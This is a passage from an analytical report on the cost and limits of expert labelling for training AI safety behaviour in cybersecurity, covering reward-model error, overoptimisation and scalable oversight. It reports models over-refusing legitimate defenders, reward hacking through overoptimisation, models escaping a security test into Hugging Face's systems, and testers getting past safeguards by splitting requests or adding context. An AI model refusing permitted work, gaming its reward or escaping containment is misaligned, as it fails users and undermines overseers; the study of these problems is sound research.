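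When the policy changes, the developer doesn't always have to go back to the experts. If the experts recorded whether each request involved source code or a compiled program, a short script could apply the new policy to the old labels. A script won't work when attackers invent a technique the experts never considered.

Labels also go out of date as the model changes. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes collecting comparisons for Meta's chatbot in weekly batches, so that the reward model could be trained on answers from the latest version. A reward model trained only on an old version's mistakes may score the new version's mistakes incorrectly.

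### What expert testers produce

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, give some of the few public figures for outside experts' time. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. That averages one request every 41 seconds, too fast for anyone to have weighed each answer carefully.

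The firm's task was to get the model to help build working attacks, and it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic then reviewed them against its policy. One involved finding and patching a vulnerability, which the policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into smaller requests, each defensive or educational and permitted. The questions about the water company raised the same difficulty, and here it took a second round of judgement to decide what the testers had found.

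Testers succeed if they find one way past the safeguards, but a training set also needs judgements on ordinary requests, including many that the model should simply answer. A tester's transcripts can become training data only after someone labels them, so testing hours don't count towards the labelling total. Time spent by early users shouldn't be counted either. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but they were reporting on their own uses of the model and may not have been experts in any dangerous field.

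The biology figures in Anthropic's card are just as small. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. That comes to 80 biologist-hours if all five worked throughout. For a test of RNA design, the card compares the model with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has assessed since 2018.

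The card also has an example of experts disagreeing. Reviewers scored how much the model would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon, from 0 for nothing beyond a textbook to 4 for the insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. Three chemists are too few to show how often experts disagree, but a developer who had asked only the third would have been told that the model added nothing beyond a textbook.

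### How many labels training uses

Published label counts are hard to compare because they use different units. InstructGPT's count is about 33,000 prompts, but raters ranked between four and nine answers to each. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2.

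A language model judged the preference pairs for Tülu 3, whose largest version came out in January 2025. Lambert puts the recipe at around a million pairs, but the preference sets that the Allen Institute for AI published hold only about 270,000 to 360,000, depending on the model's size. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for preference selection, according to its 2026 card, which doesn't give the number of comparisons they make. Most of the judgements in these totals didn't need an expert.

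### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants 20,000 expert comparisons for one security behaviour. Two experts judge each pair independently, and each spends 15 minutes on it. The work takes 20,000 × 0.25 × 2 = 10,000 hours, or about six person-years at 1,700 hours a year. At $150 an hour it costs $1.5 million, or $75 per pair, before the recruiter's fee. At the $250 an hour that Mercor offers its most distinguished researchers, it costs $2.5 million.

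| Plan | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 pairs, two experts, 15 minutes each | 10,000 | $1.5 million |
| The same, with a third expert for the 20% of pairs on which the first two disagree | 11,000 | $1.65 million |
| The same as the first, but an hour per judgement | 40,000 | $6 million |
| The first plan, repeated every quarter for a year | 40,000 | $6 million |
| Ten behaviours, each repeated every quarter for a year | 400,000 | $60 million |

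A large laboratory could afford the first plan and could probably recruit enough people for it. Mercor's labelling notice offered two or three weeks of work at 20 hours or more a week. On those terms, each person would give at least 40 to 60 hours, and the plan would need about 170 to 250 people. That is only 3 to 5% of the qualified people in the world, even using the pessimistic guess of 5,500. Recruitment would limit the plan in narrow specialities. If only 100 people could judge attacks on a particular browser engine, each would have to give 100 hours, and rival laboratories would want to hire the same people.

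Repeating the labelling burdens the large laboratory more than any single purchase does. The last plan in the table would occupy about 235 full-time experts indefinitely. The laboratory could cut that number by redoing only the labels that a new policy or technique affects, since many judgements about flawed code will still hold.

Money would limit a start-up sooner. It might pay $1.5 million once for a behaviour central to its product, but many young companies could not afford $6 million a year. An academic group could not afford even the one-off $1.5 million. A labelling budget of $50,000 pays for 667 pairs, each labelled by two experts. Researchers may persuade colleagues to label for free, but then they depend on goodwill for work that Mercor's customers buy at $100 an hour or more. Neither a start-up nor an academic group would easily get a year of a nuclear agency's time.

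The premise that expert time is scarce is therefore weak for a rich laboratory training one behaviour on unclassified material, but much stronger for small developers, secret subjects and very narrow specialities. These estimates depend most on the assumed 20,000 comparisons. If 2,000 were enough, the first plan would cost $150,000, and a start-up could afford to repeat it. If the behaviour took as many comparisons as Llama 2, the same method would take 700,000 hours and cost $105 million.

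## What a model learns from too few labels

The bottleneck argument's third premise is that training needs more labels than the experts' hours yield, and the budgets above started from a guess of 20,000 comparisons. Training on too few labels can cause three problems. The reward model may be imprecise, because a small set of labels doesn't average out the raters' inconsistency. It may have to extrapolate, because no expert labelled anything like the request it is scoring. It may also learn a mistake its raters make consistently. More labels from the same people on the same subjects fix only the imprecision.

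### Random error

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a formula for how quickly the imprecision falls. They treat the true reward as a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and the answer. (Two invented examples would be whether the answer contains working code and whether it explains how to patch the flaw.) The reward model has to learn the d weights from n comparisons. If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, then with probability at least 1 − δ

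error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Because the constant C doesn't change with n, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n).

If a developer cuts the labels by a factor of 25, from 10,000 to 400, the error grows by a factor of √25, or 5. Suppose that with 10,000 labels the reward model is typically off by 0.2 when it estimates the gap between two answers. With 400 labels it will be off by about 1. If the true gap is 1 and the errors follow a bell curve, the reward model will then score the worse answer higher about 16% of the time, up from almost never.

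The theorem assumes that the features stay fixed during training, but developers usually adjust the whole network, so nobody can determine d for a real reward model, and C is unknown too. The formula is therefore useful for comparing datasets but not for calculating how many labels a given behaviour needs. It suggests why that number could vary so much between behaviours, since one that depends on 100 times as many features needs about 100 times as many labels for the same error.

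The accuracy of each label matters as well. Suppose perfect judges would choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/2 + s, and a rater records the wrong choice with probability ε. The probability that the rater records A is then

1/2 + (1 − 2ε) × s

The mistakes shrink the signal from s to (1 − 2ε)s but leave the random scatter of the labels almost unchanged. Because scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many to measure the signal equally well. The information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.64 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.16 for one who is right 70% of the time, so one label from the better rater is as informative as four from the other. At 60% accuracy it takes 16 labels to match one at 90%, and at 50% no number is enough. In the budget above, one expert judgement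 cost $37.50, so 70%-accurate labels would be better value at less than about $9.40 each.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, and that the pairs are close calls. On lopsided pairs, where perfect judges would nearly all agree, one accurate label is worth more than four of the less accurate ones. Error rates also vary in practice, because reviewers miss some flaws far more often than others.

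A recent experiment gives some idea of how accurate security experts are. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security researchers to score requests for a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a vulnerability. Scores ran from 1, for code that only shows an attacker could reach the flaw, to 4, for code that amounts to a working attack. Pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request was safe (1 or 2) or risky (3 or 4). If each request has a right answer and the experts err independently, we would expect 82.4% agreement from experts who each classify about 90% of requests correctly.

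### Requests that no expert labelled

Zhu and colleagues' error formula covers only the features on which the compared answers differed. If every labelled pair concerned websites, the developer learns nothing from the labels about features that matter only for industrial machinery. The reward model will still score an answer about a water pump's controller, and that score looks the same as one based on a thousand labels.

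Zhu and colleagues prove that, in some cases with gaps of this kind, a model that always picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the reward model is trained on. The reward model's errors are largest on answers that few comparisons cover. It scores some of those answers too high, so a model that picks the top score tends to choose them.

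Their remedy, pessimism, is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each score, so a poorly covered answer needs a higher estimate to win. If the labels cover the good answers adequately, the shortfall then shrinks as √(d/n) again. In security, if the labels for risky-sounding requests are mostly refusals that raters approved, refusing will be the least uncertain answer, and pessimism could favour it even when the person asking is a defender.

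Better coverage may not take many more labels. After an expert has judged 500 requests about websites, judging 50 about industrial controllers will probably teach the reward model more than judging another 500 about websites. Active learning applies this idea by choosing to label the examples that would teach the model most.

### A blind spot learned as a rule

Suppose a developer hires one expert to label code, and this expert never looks at whether a program verifies the server's name. When two programs differ only in that verification, the expert prefers the shorter one, which omits it. The reward model will learn that omitting it is slightly better, and with more labels from the same expert it will learn this more precisely.

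The total error combines a fixed part, the bias, with a random part that shrinks as labels accumulate:

total error = √(bias² + random error²)

If the bias is 0.1 and the random error is 0.25 at 400 labels, the total root-mean-square error is 0.27. At 10,000 labels, the random error falls to 0.05 and the total to 0.11. At a million labels, the random error is almost zero, but the total is still 0.10 because the bias remains. Adding a second expert who looks for the missing check that the first does not look for would help more than the extra 990,000 labels.

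Adding experts works only if their blind spots differ. Three people with the same training may all miss the same flaw, and their agreement will then look like evidence of accuracy. CyberDualEval's 90% estimate has this weakness because it counts only errors that the experts don't share.

Saebo and colleagues therefore tested the experts' scores by asking two open-weight models to build working attacks, with and without a proof of concept to start from. When the proof of concept had a score of 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 15 times out of 27 without it and 26 times with it, while MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26. With a score of 3, DeepSeek went from 14 to 17 successes out of 24, and MiMo from 11 to 18. Neither model succeeded on any of the 12 tasks with a score of 1. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the experts' scores reflect something real about how much the code helps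 an attacker.

### How optimisation makes the errors worse

A reward model with modest errors may be good enough to compare two ordinary answers. But training favours answers with unusually high scores, and those scores are the most likely to come from errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 generation. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on them. They then optimised answers against a small model and measured how the gold score changed.

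The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed

gain = D × (a − b × D)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gain = D × (a − b × log D)

D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain in the best-of-n formula peaks at 1 when D is 2 and falls back to zero when D is 4, even though the small reward model rates the answers higher there than at any smaller D. If a better reward model halves b, the gain peaks at 2 when D is 4.

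More data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, while training four times on the same data made no difference. The academic group in the budget above could afford 667 pairs, well below the threshold. However, the threshold comes from broad, everyday prompts and old models, and Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results conflicted with the finding that larger reward models need no fewer comparisons to pass it. A modern model learning a narrow behaviour might need fewer.

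Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on the comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At each size they looked for the highest gold score that optimisation could reach. That peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. One smooth curve fitted the whole range, which makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons unlikely. They conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of M. Developers with few labels should therefore stop optimising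 early.

The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. That error rate is less severe than it sounds because the noise mostly affected close calls, where a wrong label does the least harm. The law has yet to be tested with human raters or full training, since all the labels came from a model and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new model on the scores.

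This slow growth looks like good news for anyone with few labels. The theory behind it gives an upper limit on the gain that M comparisons can support:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, cutting M from 10,000 to 400 makes the error in the weights five times larger but lowers the limit by only 18%, because finding a good answer takes only a rough ordering of the candidates. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, the same cut lowers the limit by 56%. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised quantity, so these percentages are illustrative, but they show why a few hundred labels might be enough to teach general politeness and far too few to teach a model to answer questions about one browser engine.

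### Refusing defenders

A reward model trained on many requests from attackers and few from defenders may learn to score by how closely a request resembles an attacker's. Defenders use the same words as attackers, so a model trained on those scores would refuse defenders too.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, a figure that includes answers too vague to use. They refused 43.8% of requests for help securing a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of those that didn't.

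Students who said they had permission were refused more often, 21.8% of the time against 11.6%. They may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, but removing the statement from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%, though some of the refused requests might have passed on a second try anyway. A classifier that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than one that used only the presence of attack words and claims of permission, which fits the idea that the models refused requests because they resembled harmful ones. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

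Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is more informative about newer models, because the company tested them without the external filters that customers encounter. The test has 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as scanning a network or testing a website for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic ran each one ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
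|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused many more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off isn't fixed, since Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures. Mythos 5 completed nearly all the legitimate requests and refused nine in ten of the malicious ones. The test is small and Anthropic wrote it, but the results suggest that feedback-based training can teach a model to distinguish defenders from attackers in common cases.

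Customers can face far more refusals than this. Saebo and colleagues gave ten models 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, each in three versions: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and build a working attack. If explanations and low-scoring proofs of concept count as safe, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. A crude rule that allows only explanations would have refused 27% of the safe requests, so none of the five did better than that.

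Across the closed models, the providers' filters accounted for 99.5% of those refusals, including cases in which a filter handed the request to a weaker model. The refusals are therefore only weak evidence about what feedback-based training taught the models. Filters are classifiers that also learn from labels, and a shortage of expert labels may be one reason they are so blunt. Another reason is policy. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 while it improves its classifiers, and that they will keep blocking some harmless uses.

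Refusals of either kind can delay defenders in an emergency, while attackers can choose a permissive model in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, reports in *The safety penalty* that when Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have made that switch at short notice.

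### Helping attackers who use unfamiliar wording

If a model recognises danger by resemblance to labelled examples, it may miss a harmful request that looks different from them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusal policies based on broad topics block legitimate defenders and break down when an attacker disguises a request or splits it into parts. It proposes judging a request by its technical content, including how much it contributes to an attack, how difficult the work is and how often legitimate users need it. An expert who recorded those judgements separately would give the reward model more to learn from than a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

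Saebo and colleagues found that ordinary context could change whether a model helped. On a set of 50 tasks, they added a sentence to each request saying that the user was working on a lab assignment. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%, which made it more useful to attackers, while its help with safe requests didn't change. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but its help with safe requests fell from 53.4% to 37.0%, which made it less useful to defenders. Results for two other models barely changed. Here too the filters may be responsible, since Terra itself produced only seven of its refusals in the full test.

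The experts' scores suggest that even current systems are poor at distinguishing degrees of risk. Among the closed models that answered some requests for proofs of concept, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk requests and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk requests (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

### Code that looks safe

Training can even make a flaw more common if raters miss it. Suppose the reward model has learned to penalise SQL injection heavily, ignore whether code checks a server's name, and give 0.1 extra for shorter code. A program that leaves out the check is shorter, so it gets the extra 0.1. If the starting model includes the check half the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, then by the formula from the refusal example, the trained model includes it only 27% of the time.

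The evidence for this symptom is less direct than the evidence for refusals. Wen and colleagues' coding experiment suggests the same effect, but it tested whether programs worked, not whether they were secure, so nobody can infer the size of the effect in security from its figures.

### What a few hundred examples can change

Very small datasets sometimes change a model's behaviour a great deal, which is the best evidence against the third premise. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding a small set of carefully designed safety examples made open models much safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal can therefore come from a lopsided dataset as well as a small one, and the way to fix a lopsided dataset is to add more examples of requests the model should answer.

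*AnswerCarefully* (2025) reports a similar gain for a Japanese model, which gave fewer unsafe answers after training on a dedicated safety dataset and did no worse on a test of general usefulness. Including 16 copies of the safety data gave safety a larger share of the mixed training set, and this helped. Gao and colleagues gained nothing from repeating their data, but they were training a reward model, and repetition added no information about which answers people prefer.

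These datasets are for supervised fine-tuning, so they are weaker evidence about RLHF. They also mostly teach a model when to refuse, and a model trained on much of the internet can already recognise most harmful requests. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that small datasets may be enough because later training mainly shapes behaviour and doesn't have to teach the underlying knowledge again. In terms of √(d/n), the model has few new weights to learn, so a small n is enough. Recognising an unusual cryptographic flaw may be different, because the model might also lack the underlying knowledge. Results from a few hundred examples are therefore good evidence against the premise for plain refusals, but much weaker evidence against it for secure code or borderline requests.

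The change can also be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so if an attacker gets a model past those words, it may go on to give a harmful answer. The remedy was another small dataset, which taught the model to stop partway. Each of its 256 examples had a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost little general usefulness, as its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

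Later training can unintentionally undo the gains. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this with ordinary instruction data, including a set of about 50,000 examples with anything related to safety removed. A company that adapts a safe model for customer service could weaken the model's refusals without noticing. *DataRx* found that mixing in a small number of safety examples offsets much of this damage. The developer can reuse the same examples, so restoring a lost refusal takes some computing but no new expert time, as long as the old labels are still correct.

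## Making a few experts' judgement go further

The bottleneck argument's last premise is that nothing else can supply the labels. One way to test this is to ask experts for less. They could label only the most useful cases, write rules for a model to apply, or explain their judgements in detail so that a reward model learns more from each one. Alternatively, non-experts or models could do most of the judging, with experts checking the results. These methods can all save expert time, but they also apply an expert's judgement, including any mistakes, to many more answers.

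### Choosing which cases to label

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a five-step active learning process that Google used to train models to detect unsafe advertisements.

1. A language model with no training for the task reads a description of the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and labels a very large set of ads. Fewer than 1% of the ads really are clickbait, and the model misses many of those.
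2. A program groups similar ads, keeping the ones labelled clickbait apart from the ones labelled harmless. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless group, the model has probably confused the two.
3. Within each overlap, the program finds the pairs of ads that are most alike but have opposite labels, and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that represent a larger part of the data.
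4. The developers split the experts' labels at random, using some to fine-tune the model and the rest to measure how well it agrees with the experts.
5. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Google compared models trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives each group's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

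| Compared with the experts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | .81 | .78 |
| Crowd workers | .59 | .41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | .36 | .23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | .56 | .38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | .24 | .13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | .25 | .13 |

Expert labels closed 44% of the gap between the larger crowd-trained model (3.25 billion parameters) and the experts on the easier task, and 27% on the harder one. The smaller model (1.8 billion) did no better with expert labels than with crowd labels, but a few hundred expert labels worked as well as 100,000 from the crowd. All the models stopped improving while they still agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. Even the best model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did.

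Expertise may not explain all of the experts' advantage. They labelled ads chosen for being confusing, and about 40% of those broke the policy, compared with about 5% of the crowd's ads. The experiment changed the labellers, the way ads were chosen and the share that broke the policy all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Krause and Chang found that expert labels needed a kappa above about .8 to beat crowd labels reliably. That threshold isn't exact, since the larger model also improved on the harder task, where the experts reached .78. Some security labels would meet it, such as those from the two researchers who checked developers' code against a written list of misuses and reached .97. But the three experts who scored requests for CyberDualEval agreed only 82.4% of the time on whether a request was safe or risky, a kappa of at most about .65 if each called the same share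 of requests risky. Google's method therefore looks better suited to well-defined flaws in code than to borderline requests.

The easier task took about 650 labelled examples, including those used for measurement. If two security experts each spent 15 minutes on every example, at $150 an hour, the work would take 325 hours in total and cost just under $49,000, which even the academic group in the earlier budget could afford.

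The risk is that the starting model influences which programs the experts see. If it labels every program without a server-name check as safe, similar programs won't get opposite labels, and the method may never send any of them to an expert. The developer could add a random sample, but a flaw present in one program in 1,000 has only a 48% chance of appearing in a random sample of 650. The method also can't reveal the experts' blind spots, because it measures success by agreement with the experts.

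### Writing the rules once

Experts can also write down what they look for and have a model apply it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the results. A model then compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replace human labels in training the reward model. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall the text of a safety policy and reason about it before answering. A developer can also have a model write examples of what the rules allow and forbid, then train a classifier on them.

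The rules still come from people, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes both RLHF and constitutional AI as ultimately depending on human judgement.

A mistake in a rule affects every label made with it. Suppose an expert writes that programs must connect to servers over an encrypted connection but forgets to require that they check the server's name. All 44 programs that professional developers wrote in the experiment on secure connections would pass. The mistake is easy to correct, though, because the expert only has to add a sentence and the model can relabel everything. If people had made the labels, someone would have to look at each program again.

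The model also has to apply the rules as the expert would. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested this with an AI judge that rated how well other models' answers were sourced. Experts guided one version of the judge. For comparison, two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had to work out their own standards from example questions, answers and citations, without seeing any expert ratings. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts more closely than either agent did.

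But it didn't agree with them closely. Its rank correlation with the experts' ratings of whole answers was .37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, the judge would put two randomly chosen answers in the experts' order about 63% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The comparison was preliminary, and the quality of sources is a broad judgement. A rule such as "the program checks the server's name" leaves much less to interpret, so a model might apply it far more reliably.

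### Written comments as well as scores

When an expert only marks which of two programs is better, the reasons go unrecorded. Ye and Benton tested whether written comments let a reward model learn from fewer judgements in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). They trained a model against a reward model, collected comments on its latest answers, used the comments to improve the reward model, and resumed training. The comments were meant to correct the reward model before over-optimisation against it did much damage.

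Both experiments used AI models in place of human experts. In one, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 commented on the plans. For comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 answers. They counted the resulting improvement as 100%.

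| How the reward model used the expert | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only to decide when to stop training | 8% | 39% |
| Marking guide in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The marking guides helped Qwen3-8B but not Haiku 4.5, which did at least as well with the original prompt. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit marking guidance. That is discouraging for developers who hope to save expert time by putting good rules in a strong model's prompt. Fine-tuning on the comments, however, worked with both models.

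Fine-tuning still took thousands of comments. The smallest runs used 3,000 at first and 1,500 in each later round. If a security expert needed an hour for each detailed comment, at $150 an hour, the first set would cost $450,000 and each later round $225,000. With five later rounds, the total would exceed the $1.5 million budgeted earlier for 20,000 comparisons.

Testing the marking guides took more work than writing them. Each guide drew on only ten of the expert's assessments, but the researchers needed another 800 to 960 to see which guides matched the expert best, and 100 more each time they checked for over-optimisation. An expert may therefore need weeks to check whether a model properly applies a page of rules that took an afternoon to write.

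The comments did carry useful information. A reward model that learned only from the scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of every update. One that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both. Picking the answers on which the reward model disagreed most with the expert, or with itself, produced marking guides and worked examples no better than picking answers at random. The researchers had a pool of only about 100 answers, while Google had a huge collection of ads to search, so active learning may have had too few answers to choose from.

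The study treats the expert's score as the truth, so it can't show what happens when the expert is wrong. If Claude Opus had ignored a serious fault, a reward model that learned to ignore it too would have been marked correct. Human experts may also be less consistent than a model and less willing to write thousands of long comments. The researchers acknowledge that using a model as the expert simplifies the problem. They also ran each method only once or twice.

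### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can judge a whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use specialists who can only say whether a problem belongs to their own field.

Suppose a company wants to know how often a model correctly identifies the cause of a break-in. There are four possible causes: a stolen password, a flaw in a website, a malicious email attachment and a badly configured cloud server. The company has a specialist in each, and it sends each case to one of them at random, asking only whether the cause lies in that person's field. The answer is usually no, which rules out one cause and leaves three.

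Suppose specialists rule out one cause in each of 300 cases, and in 30 of them (10%) the model had chosen that cause. The model is wrong in those 30 cases, but it will also be wrong in others. When it is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong causes, and a randomly chosen specialist rules out that one a third of the time. So the true error rate is about three times 10%, or 30%, and the model's accuracy is about 70%.

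With K possible answers, the formula is

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out answer. In the example, that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Each of these judgements carries less information than a full answer. If the model's true accuracy is A, the company needs

1 + (K − 2) / A

times as many of them for an equally precise estimate. That is about 3.9 times as many in the example. With 16 possible causes and a model that is right only 20% of the time, it would be 71 times as many. The method works best when there are few possible answers and the model is already fairly good.

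Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers. On American medical licensing questions, they estimated a model's accuracy at 90.6% from ruled-out answers alone, compared with 92.7% from the full set of correct answers. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise a model's work, and the resulting methods beat hand-designed ones on three tests. But they generated the ruled-out answers from the answer key, so the tests did not include the mistakes specialists might make.

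Real mistakes could badly distort the accuracy estimate, because the formula multiplies them. If specialists' errors shift q by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy shifts by three points with four possible causes and by 15 points with 16. The list of causes might also be incomplete. If an intruder came in through a supplier's software, all four specialists could truthfully say that the cause wasn't in their field, and the formula would treat those answers as ordinary evidence about the other causes. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs changes when fields overlap or experts are unsure, and may not suit open-ended problems. They add that malicious actors could use oversight methods like theirs to train a system towards harmful goals.

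### Non-experts with a model's help

If a model can explain what to look for, a non-expert might do some of the specialist's work. A critic is a model that points out possible faults in another model's answer, so that a person only has to check whether each fault is real. In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides between them. Both methods are forms of scalable oversight, which aims to help a limited number of people supervise AI systems whose output is too difficult or too plentiful to check unaided.

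Researchers test such methods with sandwiching experiments, so called because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts supervise the model with some kind of assistance, and the experts then judge the result. The assistance has worked if the result is nearly as good as the experts would have achieved. The test still requires experts, but they don't have to label all the training data.

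In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to help non-experts specify a website. Their system split the job into small decisions, asked the user to choose or rank options, and adapted later questions to the answers. It then wrote a requirements document, which the researchers scored by the share of the user's intended requirements it met.

The largest reported gain was 54%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the new system. That figure overstates the method's advantage, because Google's coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, and the new system beat it by only 19%. The new system beat the better of the two alternatives by 33% with GPT-5 and by about 4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

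The main results provide little evidence about human supervision in security. One language model played the users and another did the scoring, although the researchers checked both against people. They also made the target documents more like a non-expert's requirements by leaving out low-level technical details, which is where a missing name check would appear. A system like this could still ask a user how the program should verify a server, but only if its designer or its underlying model had identified the question as important.

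Experiments suggest that human judges can struggle to make good use of a model's help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience to assess how tutors praised students, with or without advice from an AI system. People with the advice did better than people without it, but worse than the system alone. The non-tutors gained more because they usually followed the advice, while the experienced tutors often overrode it when it was right. If non-experts improve mainly by agreeing with the model, they will catch few of its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found it hard to help judges who could see the output of a system they knew was usually, but not always, correct.

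Another approach is to ask people only about the cases where they do better than the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared how well the two judged the factual accuracy of written answers. The model was more accurate than human raters when it was confident, but less accurate when it wasn't. The researchers therefore gave people only the 611 answers on which the model's confidence was 75% or less, and tested nine kinds of assistance, including a debate. For security, this has the same weakness as Google's selection method, because no one would review a flaw that the model was confidently wrong about.

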